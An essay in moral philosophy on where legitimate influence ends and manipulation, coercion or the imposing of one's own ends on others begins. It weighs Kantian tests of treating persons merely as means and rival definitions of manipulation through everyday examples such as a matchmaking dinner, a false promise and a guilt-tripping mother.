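# Coordinating people and imposing ends on them: where legitimate influence stops

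## Ends, influence and autonomy

People who live and work together shape one another's conduct all the time, through advice, example, charm, rules and sometimes threats. Moral philosophers ask which of these influences leave a person in charge of her own life and which make her serve someone else's purposes. The question arises in work on autonomy, authority, manipulation and paternalism, and doctors, legislators, advertisers and parents face it in practice. Plato already set reasoned argument against rhetoric, but *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) traces the English word "manipulation", in the sense of steering other people's minds, only to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning only to the 1970s.

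Suppose Nora gives a dinner for six. She seats Anna beside Daniel, pours plenty of wine, and tells neither of them that she hopes they will like each other. If Anna has complained all winter that she never meets anyone, and freezes whenever a friend announces an introduction, Nora has tactfully done her a good turn. Now suppose instead that Anna, who shares Nora's flat and pays half the rent, has a job offer in another city, and Nora thinks a romance would keep her in town. Nora does the same things and Anna enjoys the evening just as much, but if Nora is doing it for the rent, she is using her friend.

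People cannot avoid the problem by giving up this kind of influence. They smile at clerks and dress up for job interviews, and, as Cohen points out, neither the smile nor the suit is an argument. He adds that letting others see one's suffering, so that they feel some sympathy, may be necessary for living together at all. Nora could not influence someone who was unmoved by any tone of voice or sign of distress, but such a person would be very hard to live with. Being open to this influence also leaves people vulnerable to manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that a large portion of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation, and that even ordinarily decent people who would never steal from or assault anyone commit them.

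### The terms

An end is what a person is ultimately trying to achieve, and a means is what she does to achieve it. Suppose Anna is taking the train to her mother's birthday. If the train is cancelled, she will take the bus without regret, because the train was only a means. A person's authorship is her standing as the one who sets and revises her own ends.

Coordination brings several people's actions into a pattern that each needs the others to follow. When four friends agree to meet under the station clock at eight, the clock doesn't matter to them as long as everyone turns up at the same place. The agreement changes what they do without changing what they want.

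Rational persuasion offers a person reasons to weigh, as when Daniel tells Anna that the flat she likes floods every spring and shows her the insurance claims. Coercion gets someone to act by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. For example, a landlord might threaten to put a tenant and her children on the street that night unless she drops her complaint. Manipulation is influence that fits neither description and that people usually regard as suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of her plan and might sulk until she gives in. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of manipulation, with some stressing trickery, some pressure, and some damage to the person's reasoning.

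The borders between kinds of influence are also blurry. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg placed ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, from physical compulsion to simple requests, and put the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion. Condemning everything between persuasion and coercion as "manipulation" would leave rational argument as the only decent way to affect another person, a standard that few people could accept on reflection and nobody could follow.

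Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. For example, a doctor might keep a diagnosis from a patient because he thinks she will be happier not knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the agent acts only because he believes the act will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) calls the end benevolent and the means coercive. But the doctor threatens nobody, so the Encyclopedia's broader definition seems better, though it is harder to apply. A wife who hides her sleeping pills because she fears her husband may kill himself acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty.

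Autonomy means governing oneself by values and decisions that are one's own. A nurse who leaves the profession because she has come to care more about painting acts autonomously, even if her colleagues disapprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Theories differ on what makes them so. A man who has the money and time to leave home, and whom nothing prevents from going, is free to leave, but his autonomy is in doubt if he wants to leave only because his brother has spent years lying to him about the family.

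The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Most adults have basic autonomy, and it protects them from unchecked paternalism. A person can also lack it in just one area. On some views, a smoker who otherwise governs her life well cannot govern her smoking.

### Part author of a life

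The idea of authorship takes its name from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which describes the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz means autonomy as an achievement. Whether a life is autonomous depends on how it came about, so a description of it must include what the person might have done instead as well as what she did. Raz also recognises a capacity for autonomy, but he values it only because he values its exercise.

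The word "part" matters because circumstances that nobody controls deeply shape every life. Still, Enoch (2023) remarks in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that being part author of a life differs from being merely its protagonist. He also stresses that autonomy comes in degrees, for single decisions as much as for whole lives. On this view, the mere fact that Nora influenced Anna proves very little, so the complaint has to be about how she did it or what for.

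Raz sets three conditions for an autonomous life: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The mental abilities are rational competence, the capacity to plan and some self-awareness.

Raz says more about options. He imagines a man in a pit who can choose only among trifles, and a hounded woman who can think of nothing except staying alive. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous, because neither has an adequate range of options. An adequate range includes long-lasting choices, such as friends and careers, as well as small ones, such as when to comb one's hair. It lets people move about, use their imagination and occupy their minds, as they have an innate drive to do. It also doesn't force a person to make choices just to protect the life she already has. A threat to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys therefore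 makes his options inadequate, even if he could live well without music.

Many options exist only because other people sustain them. Anyone can design houses, but being an architect requires recognition by a profession, and living together is marriage only where a social institution makes it so. Raz concludes that autonomy is less individualistic than it sounds. Coordination therefore provides some of the lives people can choose from, and a person whom no one else could affect would have fewer options.

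The independence condition bears most directly on Nora's dinner. According to Raz, coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, so two people with identical options can differ in autonomy. If a host fells a tree across the coast road so that a traveller will go to the mountains, he has interfered with her, although a landslide could have left her with the same options without anyone interfering. Manipulation need not remove any options. Raz writes that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", a sentence quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation.

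Critics dispute several parts of this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) starts from a thinner idea, self-government, and notes that governing oneself does not guarantee a wider range of options later. Raz also holds that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good ends, so a person loses nothing important when evil options disappear. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) rejects this claim as too strong, but finds his view of coercion more deeply relational than other readers may have noticed. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may lack an adequate range of options unless they have access to some that are immoral in some respects.

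A different worry, which Burra takes from Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), concerns the word "coercion" itself. The book surveys contract law, adoption, blackmail, forced confessions, plea bargains and the defence of duress, and finds no single theory of coercion behind them all. Informal pressure may count as coercion in one setting, while a question of moral responsibility may require something much stronger. Wertheimer concluded that a claim of coercion is largely the result of a moral inquiry, not its starting point. If he is right, and if something similar holds for manipulation, as the disputes over its definition suggest, then deciding what to call Nora's dinner will not tell anyone whether she did wrong.

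### Weak manipulation and the substitution of ends

Two labels are useful here, though neither is an established term in philosophy. The first, *weak manipulation*, means the mild non-rational influence in ordinary cooperation, such as Nora's candles and wine, or the big smile that Cohen imagines a tenant giving a grouchy landlord on the stairs. Weak manipulation is not automatically wrong. Elsewhere Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" and finds it implausible that something so important to cooperation is bad at its core. Other philosophers would reserve the word "manipulation" for conduct that deserves some blame. Using the label does not require taking a side in that dispute, since both sides agree that the smile is harmless.

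Influence is a *substitution of ends* when it makes a person's conduct or desires serve someone else's end in place of her own. A baker who sells bread for profit does not do this, because the sale serves his end alongside his customer's, which is to get breakfast. By contrast, in the case where Nora wants the rent, she doesn't care which city would be better for Anna.

The closest idea in the literature is Massimo Renzo's. In work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, he argues that a manipulator puts a person's practical reasoning at the service of the manipulator's ends, which makes manipulation a special form of what Kant forbade, treating persons merely as means. Renzo's account covers more than the substitution of one person's ends for another's. Suppose Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into keeping the resolution.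 Renzo says that Irving still imposes an end of his own, namely that Tonya should reach her goal. But the goal is hers, so Irving has not substituted his end for hers in the sense meant here. If he wrongs her, he does so by manipulating her judgement instead of appealing to it, which is a separate complaint.

### Five questions to put to a case

Most cases fall somewhere between the smile on the stairs and the scheme about the rent. Five questions help to place them, though no single question is decisive and the answers often conflict.

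*Whose end explains the influence?* One way to find out is to ask whether the influence would continue if a suspected end were gone. If Nora would lose all interest in Daniel as soon as Anna's job offer fell through, the rent explains the dinner. Motives are often mixed, and a gain for the influencer doesn't by itself show whose end explains the influence. The question matters even to someone who cares only about welfare. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) points out that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, and those people are likely to know things about their lives that outsiders don't.

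*Does it work through the person's own weighing of reasons?* *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In Enoch's example, you know that your partner gives way more easily after a good meal, so you wait until after dinner to raise the subject of the holiday. She agrees to the place you wanted, and she will enjoy it more than her own choice. Enoch thinks that you have still fallen short of respecting her autonomy, whether or not you did anything impermissible, and he invites doubters to picture a relationship in which almost every exchange goes like this. The smile at the clerk doesn't work through the clerk's weighing of reasons either, so failing this test cannot be enough to make influence wrong. Repetition and the size of the stakes seem to matter a good deal.

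*Would it survive being made public?* The influence should still work, and the person should still accept it, if she knew how and why someone was using it. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), propose a similar "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. If Nora confessed the next morning, the Anna who wanted to meet someone would probably laugh, while the Anna with the job offer would get ready to leave. The timing of disclosure also matters, because telling the guest of honour about a surprise party beforehand would ruin it, but most are happy to hear the whole story afterwards. Openness doesn't prove that an influence is legitimate, since a teenager who nags for a new phone and a robber both make their influence obvious.

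*Can she refuse easily?* Anna can talk to the guest on her other side and go home at ten. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, three writers on medical ethics, describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it plain that she will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse without great difficulty, but that would make things awkward with someone he depends on, and a doctor can easily overlook this. Being able to refuse easily also protects only people who notice that they might want to, so an influence can leave every option open and still violate Raz's independence condition.

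One test of influence is whether it changes a person's means or her ends. A seat-belt law corrects a driver's means if she already prefers safety to convenience, but a helmet law overrules a motorcyclist's end if he really does prefer to feel the wind in his hair. Nora's well-meant dinner looks like help with means, since Anna wanted to meet someone and Nora arranged it. But that depends on how we describe what Anna wanted. If she had hoped to meet someone by chance, and would think less of a romance that a friend had planned, then meeting by chance was part of her end, and Nora has interfered with it.

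## The false promise and ends that cannot be shared

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a man who needs money and asks an acquaintance for a loan, promising to repay it although he doesn't intend to. Kant thought that the man wrongly uses the lender. But people often use one another, usually without doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use customers to get tips, and customers, who use waiters to get a meal. Likewise, a taxi passenger uses the driver to get to the station, and she uses him to earn the fare. The passenger can tell the driver what he wants and still get the ride, but the borrower wouldn't get the loan if he told the lender that he didn't intend to repay it.

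Kant's formula of humanity is that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". To treat someone as an end is, roughly, to respect her as a being with dignity who has purposes of her own, not to treat her as a goal. Kant thought the ban on treating people merely as means was absolute, so a surgeon may not take the organs of one unwilling patient to save five others. Obeying the ban isn't enough to make conduct right, though, because a man who shows contempt for a stranger may wrong the stranger without using him for anything.

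Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has proposed a definition of "using" that does not imply blame. One person uses another if she intentionally does something to or with him to achieve an end, and intends his presence or participation to contribute to it. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child falling through a balcony railing does not use the spectator, who is just in her way. By this definition the borrower uses the lender, but the passenger also uses the driver, so we still need to know what "merely" adds.

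### What the lender cannot agree to

Kant explains briefly that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot himself "contain the end of this action". Philosophers have drawn separate tests from the remark about agreement and the remark about the end.

Onora O'Neill developed the test of agreement. On her reading, I treat someone merely as a means if he cannot consent to my use of him, and he can consent only if he could stop me by refusing. The lender agrees to a loan, but he has no chance to refuse what the borrower is really doing, because he doesn't know about it. A mugger's victim knows what is going on, but the mugger will take her wallet even if she refuses. An attraction of O'Neill's reading is that it explains what is wrong with deception and coercion in the same way, although they look so different.

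The test also rules out innocent acts. A passer-by who gives emergency resuscitation to a collapsed jogger does nothing wrong, though the jogger cannot refuse. Condemning only those who themselves take away the other person's power to refuse would clear the passer-by, but it would also clear a man who sexually assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged. And some innocent people would still fail the test. Suppose you lie to your sister-in-law about your plans for Saturday because you are organizing a surprise party for your spouse and she can't keep a secret. You have used her to keep your spouse from getting suspicious, and your lie left her no chance to object. Some philosophers accept that you treat her merely as a means, but that seems a harsh judgment.

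On Christine Korsgaard's reading, the lender cannot share the borrower's end because the false promise hides it, which prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. This seems to describe the lender's grievance well, since he might have chosen to help if the borrower had been honest.

Kerstein tests this reading with young men who are lost on a mountain late in the day, without water. They spot a hiker who had parked near them and follow him down. They could tell him, but they are embarrassed and keep out of sight. The hiker never gets to choose whether to guide them, yet it is hard to believe that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki responds by adding that the person must have a right to make the choice. On that view, the young men probably aren't merely using the hiker. But we then have to know what rights people have before we can tell who is merely using whom, and the formula of humanity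 was supposed to help us work out those rights.

Asking whether the person has in fact consented might seem simpler, but this test has counterexamples. Pauline Kleingeld proposes that we use others merely as means when we do not, as a matter of moral principle, make our use of them conditional on their genuine consent. But a doctor may have to try an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient whom nothing else can save. In a trivial case, G. A. Cohen imagined someone who, without asking, positions herself so that another person keeps the light out of her eyes.

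### Sharing an end

The other test is whether the lender could share the borrower's end, and the answer depends on which end we mean. The borrower may want the money for cancer research, which the lender may also support. But the lender cannot share the borrower's *proximate* end, the one the borrower means to bring about directly by using him. That end is to get this money and never pay it back.

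Thomas Hill has suggested that "cannot" here means logically cannot. Lending money means expecting it back, so a lender who shared the borrower's end would be making a gift. But a lender who hated the borrower might expect repayment and still hope it never came, because a default would ruin the borrower's reputation. Papadaki replies that a real lender must want his money back, not just expect it. Even if she is right about loans, the logical reading doesn't explain much about muggings. A woman might have been planning to give $100 to the man who is now pointing a gun at her, but not recognise him in the dark. This is bizarre but logically possible, and it doesn't excuse the mugger.

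Kerstein sets out a better reading, which rests on Kant's principle that anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within his power, or else give up the end. Suppose the lender needs the money back in March to pay his rent. If he also willed that the borrower never repay him, he would irrationally be willing the loss of the means to his own end. He could avoid the inconsistency by giving up on the rent, but he would refuse to do that even if he knew everything. In general, a person cannot share an end if pursuing it would be irrational given some end of her own that she would refuse to give up even if she knew the likely effects.

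Your sister-in-law's case has a different result on this reading, since nothing she wants conflicts with keeping the party secret. The same is true of a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a criminal called Brown will kill an innocent witness unless he believes a certain lie. The witness would be unconvincing if she knew it was a lie, so you deceive her and let her pass it on to Brown in good faith. She has no chance to consent, but she certainly shares your end of getting Brown to believe it.

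The shared-end test also distinguishes the lender's complaint from his financial loss. The lender may lose just as much money to an honest borrower whose shop burns down, but that borrower was trying to repay him, an end they both shared.

The test is less convincing when the lender is generous. Imagine that he is the borrower's uncle and would gladly have given him the money. He would then have been willing to give up repayment, so he could have shared the borrower's end, and on Kerstein's reading the lie does not show that his nephew treated him merely as a means. Yet the uncle could reasonably be angry, because whether to make a gift was his decision and his nephew made it for him. O'Neill's test identifies this wrong, because the uncle had no chance to refuse what his nephew was really doing.

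Competition causes the opposite problem. Two tennis players each want to finish as the top player of the year, but only one can. Neither can rationally will the other's victory, and neither is willing to withdraw, so each apparently treats the other merely as a means by trying to win. Kerstein himself regards this as a serious objection. Haggling raises it too, because a dealer holding out for £300 for a rug cannot share a buyer's end of getting it for £200.

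Each player knows what the other is after and has entered the contest on those terms. This seems more important than whether we can find a larger end that the players share, such as having a fair contest, or one that the woman and the dealer share, such as making a sale. If we may choose a larger end whenever the smaller one causes trouble, the borrower can appeal to cancer research. A player who bribes the umpire is in much the same position as the borrower, because his opponent has not agreed to play against the umpire as well.

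Passing the test also does not show that a bargain is decent. Suppose a mother cannot afford a good education for her children, and a rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. He hides nothing, and he will leave her alone if she refuses. She may even be willing to give up every end of her own that conflicts with his. Many people would still say he is just using her. If they are right, an end that the other person cannot share is at best one sign of wrongful use, and people can exploit each other even when they can share the end.

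### Parfit's gangster

Parfit's main objection is to the idea that treating someone merely as a means is always wrong. On the literal reading of "merely" he adopts in *On What Matters* (2011), we treat people merely as means, roughly, if we use them and regard them as mere tools, ignoring their well-being and moral claims, and would treat them in whatever way best served our aims. A gangster might see a barista this way. He would rob her if it suited him, but today it's less trouble to pay, so he buys his coffee and leaves. He has treated her merely as a means in Parfit's sense without wronging her.

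One reply is that Kant meant something different from what Parfit does by treating someone "merely as a means." Consider a false promiser with some scruples, who would never hurt the lender's family and would drop the plan if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. He doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, so in Parfit's sense he doesn't treat the lender merely as a means. But he makes the kind of promise Kant condemned. The gangster isn't a problem for the shared-end test, since the barista can share his end of getting a coffee.

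The gangster example shows that a contemptuous attitude is different from a wrongful act, though the two can be hard to separate. Kerstein describes an elderly salesman who threatens to tell the office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gets him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She takes the threat for a joke in poor taste and gets them for him. Some philosophers think he has wronged her, while others think he has only revealed his attitude toward her. He seems worse than the gangster because he tried to coerce her.

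One could also accept the Kantian readings of what it is to treat someone merely as a means, but deny that doing so is always wrong. If two muggers attack a man and he shoves one into the other to get away, he uses the mugger he shoves, who has no chance to refuse. We could make an exception for people who are protecting themselves or others from that sort of treatment. A harder case is using one person, without giving him any chance to refuse, to save a million from a nuclear war. Some philosophers conclude that treating someone merely as a means is always wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a strong moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Kant would not have agreed, but the lender's complaint is just as strong on this weaker view, since nothing comparable is at stake in an ordinary loan.

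Parfit also suggests that we do not treat people merely as means if we are careful to use them only in ways to which they could rationally consent, which they can do if they have sufficient reasons. Those reasons include the good of strangers. A healthy patient may then have sufficient reason to let a surgeon kill him for his organs to save five others, so the surgeon might not be treating him merely as a means even while he begs for his life. Kerstein points out in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* (2023) that a proposal by Ronald Green, which relies on what people could "impartially accept", may have the same implication. The lender's case was clear because the lender himself would not have agreed, and the patient does not agree either, even if someone more impartial might have.

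### Whose reasoning does the work

A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan depends on the lender's judgement, unlike a thief who empties the lender's desk at night. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, as making a person's reasoning serve someone else's ends, rests on this kind of dependence. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation quotes, he argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short, and that her capacity to respond to them is "not extinguished, but exploited".

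Caution therefore doesn't always protect the lender. If he asks for references, the borrower can forge some, and the more sensibly the lender reasons from them, the more likely he is to hand over the money. Sarah Buss has argued that manipulation has little to do with autonomy, because its victims go on making their own choices. Renzo can accept that victims go on choosing, since on his account the manipulator is using their ability to choose.

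Renzo allows that a person can fall short either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second failure covers the generous uncle, who had good reason to help his nephew but handed over the money because he believed a false promise. Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, asks which reasons accounts like this one refer to. The uncle responds perfectly well to the situation as he sees it, and his response is mistaken only when judged by the facts. So Renzo seems to need to judge people's responses by the facts, at least in this case.

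Sophie Gibert thinks this attention to the victim's reasoning is a mistake. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) says most philosophers believe they can explain what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong. On her Reductive View, the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". The borrower wrongs the lender by infringing his right to his money, perhaps, or a right not to be deceived, and the explanation need not mention the lender's practical agency.

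Her evidence is a set of cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without, she thinks, doing anything even pro tanto wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before sweaters so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A lawyer picks a charming family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he tries something rash. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also denies that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, arguing that none of deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy is present in every case.

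In an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) answers that people do argue about the ethics of such tactics in law, business and sport, so Gibert cannot just rely on her intuition that they are fine. Even if the tactics are fine, he thinks manipulation may still be wrong by default, meaning wrong unless something special justifies or excuses it. In a game, the justification could come from competitive conventions that give the players and others things they all value. Gibert also describes a negotiator who plays on a hostage-taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender, and says nobody owes the man an apology afterwards. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is certainly wrong by default.

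The false promise can't settle this dispute, because everyone agrees that the borrower infringes some right of the lender's. We need a case where someone has a complaint about manipulation but it is hard to find any other right that was infringed. In Gibert's example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, and hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Tom has no right to a date with Sue, and Molly hasn't lied to him. Gibert answers that he has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert introduces this right just to handle the case, without a general theory of the rights that protect us from interference. Gibert would also have to explain why we have a right against being misled but none against manipulation.

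The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry, that Gibert needs rights we have independent reason to believe in, and notes that Renzo criticises her view in another paper, *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). His general account suggests one reply to her. A natural explanation of why Tom would have a right not to be misled is that Molly has no business turning his own reasoning against him, but then the right rests on the wrong that Renzo describes and cannot replace it. Gibert could answer that a right against being misled is familiar enough to need no such support. She seems more convincing about the saleswoman, whose customer can still read the price tags, and Renzo more convincing about Tom.

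### Making the end public

The borrower's false promise fails the publicity test. To pass, an influence must still work when the person knows about it, and the person must still accept it. The false promise fails the first condition because it stops working once the lender knows the truth. A mugging works in the open but fails the second condition because the victim doesn't accept it. A taxi ride meets both. The test reflects the concerns that O'Neill and Korsgaard found in Kant, since a person who knows what is going on may be able to refuse, and can at least decide whether she wants any part in it.

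Politicians can use the borrower's method on a whole population. Renzo, writing about manipulation in war, notes that governments sometimes conceal their real aims, particularly when revealing them would make it hard to win support for the war. A soldier who enlists to defend his country may be fighting for somebody's financial advantage. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle gives the example of a candidate who hides his intention to support a policy that most voters oppose. Like the lender, these voters help to bring about something they would have refused. But Noggle also discusses gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to favour one party. If it is manipulation at all, he thinks, it remains so when politicians do it openly. Gerrymandering also works just as well in the open, so the only objection to it under the publicity test is that the voters who lose by it don't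 accept it.

Someone can keep an end undisclosed without failing the test. The young men on the mountain kept quiet out of embarrassment, but if they had called out, the hiker would most likely have waved them along. Dowding and Oprea judge whether an influence is morally acceptable by criteria separate from their disclosure test. That seems wise, because many secrets are harmless.

The woman buying the rug is a harder case. She is willing to pay £280, and if she says so, the dealer will charge her £280. Her bargaining depends on his ignorance, just as the false promise depends on the lender's. But the dealer knows she is hiding her limit, and he is hiding one of his own. They can still do business when each knows this about the other, but nobody would lend if everyone knew that borrowers did not mean to repay.

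## Courtship, tact and the manipulation in ordinary cooperation

A rug dealer expects customers to hide how much they would pay, an interviewer expects candidates to dress better than usual, and people on a first date expect some charm. Or suppose a colleague is so nervous about his figures that he will fight over every line of the budget. Before the meeting, you tell him how clear his slides are, and he relaxes enough for the meeting to go on. Few people would condemn any of this, but it is neither rational argument nor coercion, which is where philosophers look for manipulation. Either some manipulation is harmless, or these acts are not manipulation and we need to know what does count.

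Two examples help compare the definitions. Leo, who wears jeans every day, buys a dark suit for a job interview. The same week he tells his mother that he will spend Christmas with his girlfriend's family, after five years in a row at home. She says that of course he must go, she will be fine by herself, and it's only a pity that she has already ordered the big turkey. Leo cancels his plans. Most people would call this a guilt trip, and would call guilt trips manipulative. Cohen thinks we wouldn't normally think of calling the suit manipulative. Wearing whatever he liked would be silly and might be disrespectful, so we would say that Leo had dressed appropriately. Yet one day's clothes tell an interviewer very little about what someone is like the rest of the year.

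### Reason and secrecy

According to Cohen, the most popular account is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities, a formula he traces to the philosopher Lawrence Stern. Strictly, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Leo's mother did not bypass his reason in this sense, since he thought about her turkey for two days. On a looser reading, every influence other than a reason bypasses reason. The guilt trip then counts as manipulation, but so do the suit, graphic pictures of what smoking does to people, and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask us to imagine being on the receiving end.

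We could say instead that emotions are part of reason, so some appeals to feeling are a kind of rational persuasion. This is plausible, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out, we would then have to know which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the question we started with.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits tricks that depend on stealth, such as misdirection, but not the guilt trip, because Leo knows what his mother is doing. Noggle makes the same point about nagging and peer pressure, which can succeed even though people usually notice them. The interviewer can see the suit, but she may have no idea how much it is swaying her, and couldn't easily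 find out. Under this definition, the suit would wrongly count as manipulation and the guilt trip would wrongly be excluded.

Other writers say that manipulators hide their intentions, rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that their methods make the real ones deniable. Leo's mother fits Whitfield's version, because she only mentioned a turkey. But teenagers who pester a friend to smoke fit neither version, because they don't hide what they want and nobody would believe them if they denied it.

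### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In his 1996 paper, Noggle compared a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and make us notice things in proportion to their importance. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

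Noggle's example of sulking shows how this can happen without a lie. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn. Gretel already knows that Hansel wants Chinese food. He sulks to make his preference weigh more with her than it should on her turn. Leo's mother does something similar when she makes one Christmas away feel like desertion. But if Leo had promised to come home and then forgotten, some guilt would be appropriate, and she could remind him of the promise without manipulating him.

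Noggle defines the ideal settings by what the influencer believes, just as a liar is someone who says what he thinks is false. Whether Leo's suit is manipulative therefore depends on his own beliefs and aims. If he thinks an employer ought to know that he can look respectable in front of clients, he is showing her something relevant. If he hopes the suit will distract her from a record of missed deadlines, he is manipulating her. True remarks can be manipulative in the same way. In one of Noggle's cases, two rivals are at dinner with the person whose affection they both want. One is a chemist who has an annoying habit of ruminating about his work at table, and the other mentions a new finding in chemistry to set him off. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but his rival has manipulated him.

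Gillian Brock objected to this view with the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in it. Noggle replied that this advertiser isn't a manipulator, just as someone who honestly preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar. He says the same of people who sulk because they really think they deserve more attention. So if Leo's mother believes that a good son comes home every year, she hasn't manipulated him, although she may be selfish. This is hard to accept, because the conversation would have gone the same way if she had known better.

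Jason Hanna avoids this result by asking whether the state of mind that the influencer induces is in fact faulty. By that standard, Leo's mother manipulates him whatever she believes about good sons. But people could then manipulate one another without knowing it, and Noggle wanted a rule that people could check their own conduct against. Anne Barnhill agrees that manipulated people fall short of ideals, but adds that they do so in ways that are typically not in their interest, or probably not in the case at hand. Her condition helps exclude tact from manipulation. Your praise may leave your nervous colleague a little more confident than his slides deserve, but that usually does him more good than harm.

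Trickery still doesn't account for every case of manipulation. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will stop being her friend unless she changes her plan, and he means it. She rightly believes him, and her dismay is appropriate. Most people would call this emotional blackmail and count it as manipulation, but it is hard to find any trick in it.

The guilt trip looks more like pressure, which is how Faden, Beauchamp and King describe the case of a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor. On their account, manipulation includes influence that is awkward to resist, but easier to resist than coercion. The guilt trip fits because Leo would have a bad conscience and face several months of sighing if he went away. The suit puts no pressure on anyone. The pressure account therefore classifies both examples as most people would, but it leaves out Iago, who uses hints and a misplaced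 handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, and could do so without pressing him at all. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

Even that claim seems too broad. An editor who tells a late contributor that she won't invite him again is putting pressure on him, but not obviously manipulating him. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. The editor is only stating her terms, whereas Leo's mother is using a weakness she knows he has.

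Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that trickery and pressure can both be manipulative because both induce mistakes. This would explain why we use one word for both. A definition of manipulation as either trickery or pressure would leave that unexplained. Tricks give people faulty beliefs or emotions. Manipulative pressure gets people to act akratically, that is, against their own judgement of what would be best. Leo could make either kind of mistake. He might come to believe that he is a bad son, or he might still think that he should take the trip but give in because he can't face another phone call. The interviewer makes no mistake if she concludes from the suit that Leo owns one, but she does if she takes it as evidence that he is hardworking.

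The claim about akrasia is the weak point. The patient who takes the drug may have decided, after thinking it over, that a good relationship with his doctor is worth a few pills. Leo may decide that a peaceful year is worth one Christmas. If they are right, neither has acted against his better judgement, but the doctor and the mother have acted just as before. Noggle could say that they are no longer manipulating anyone, only setting terms. But Leo might well say that his mother manipulated him and that he made the best of it.

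### Would an autonomous person object?

Hardly any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person, though harm is the most obvious objection to it. Leo lost the holiday he wanted, but he could resent his mother's phone call even if he had a lovely time at home. A more common explanation of why the call was wrong is that she interfered with his autonomy. Sarah Buss rejects this explanation in an influential 2005 paper, partly because victims of manipulation still make their own choices.

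Leo certainly did, since his mother needed him to make a decision and he made one. We might object that a robbery victim also decides to hand over her purse. But Buss could answer that the robber has removed her option of walking on with her money, whereas Leo could still have caught his train.

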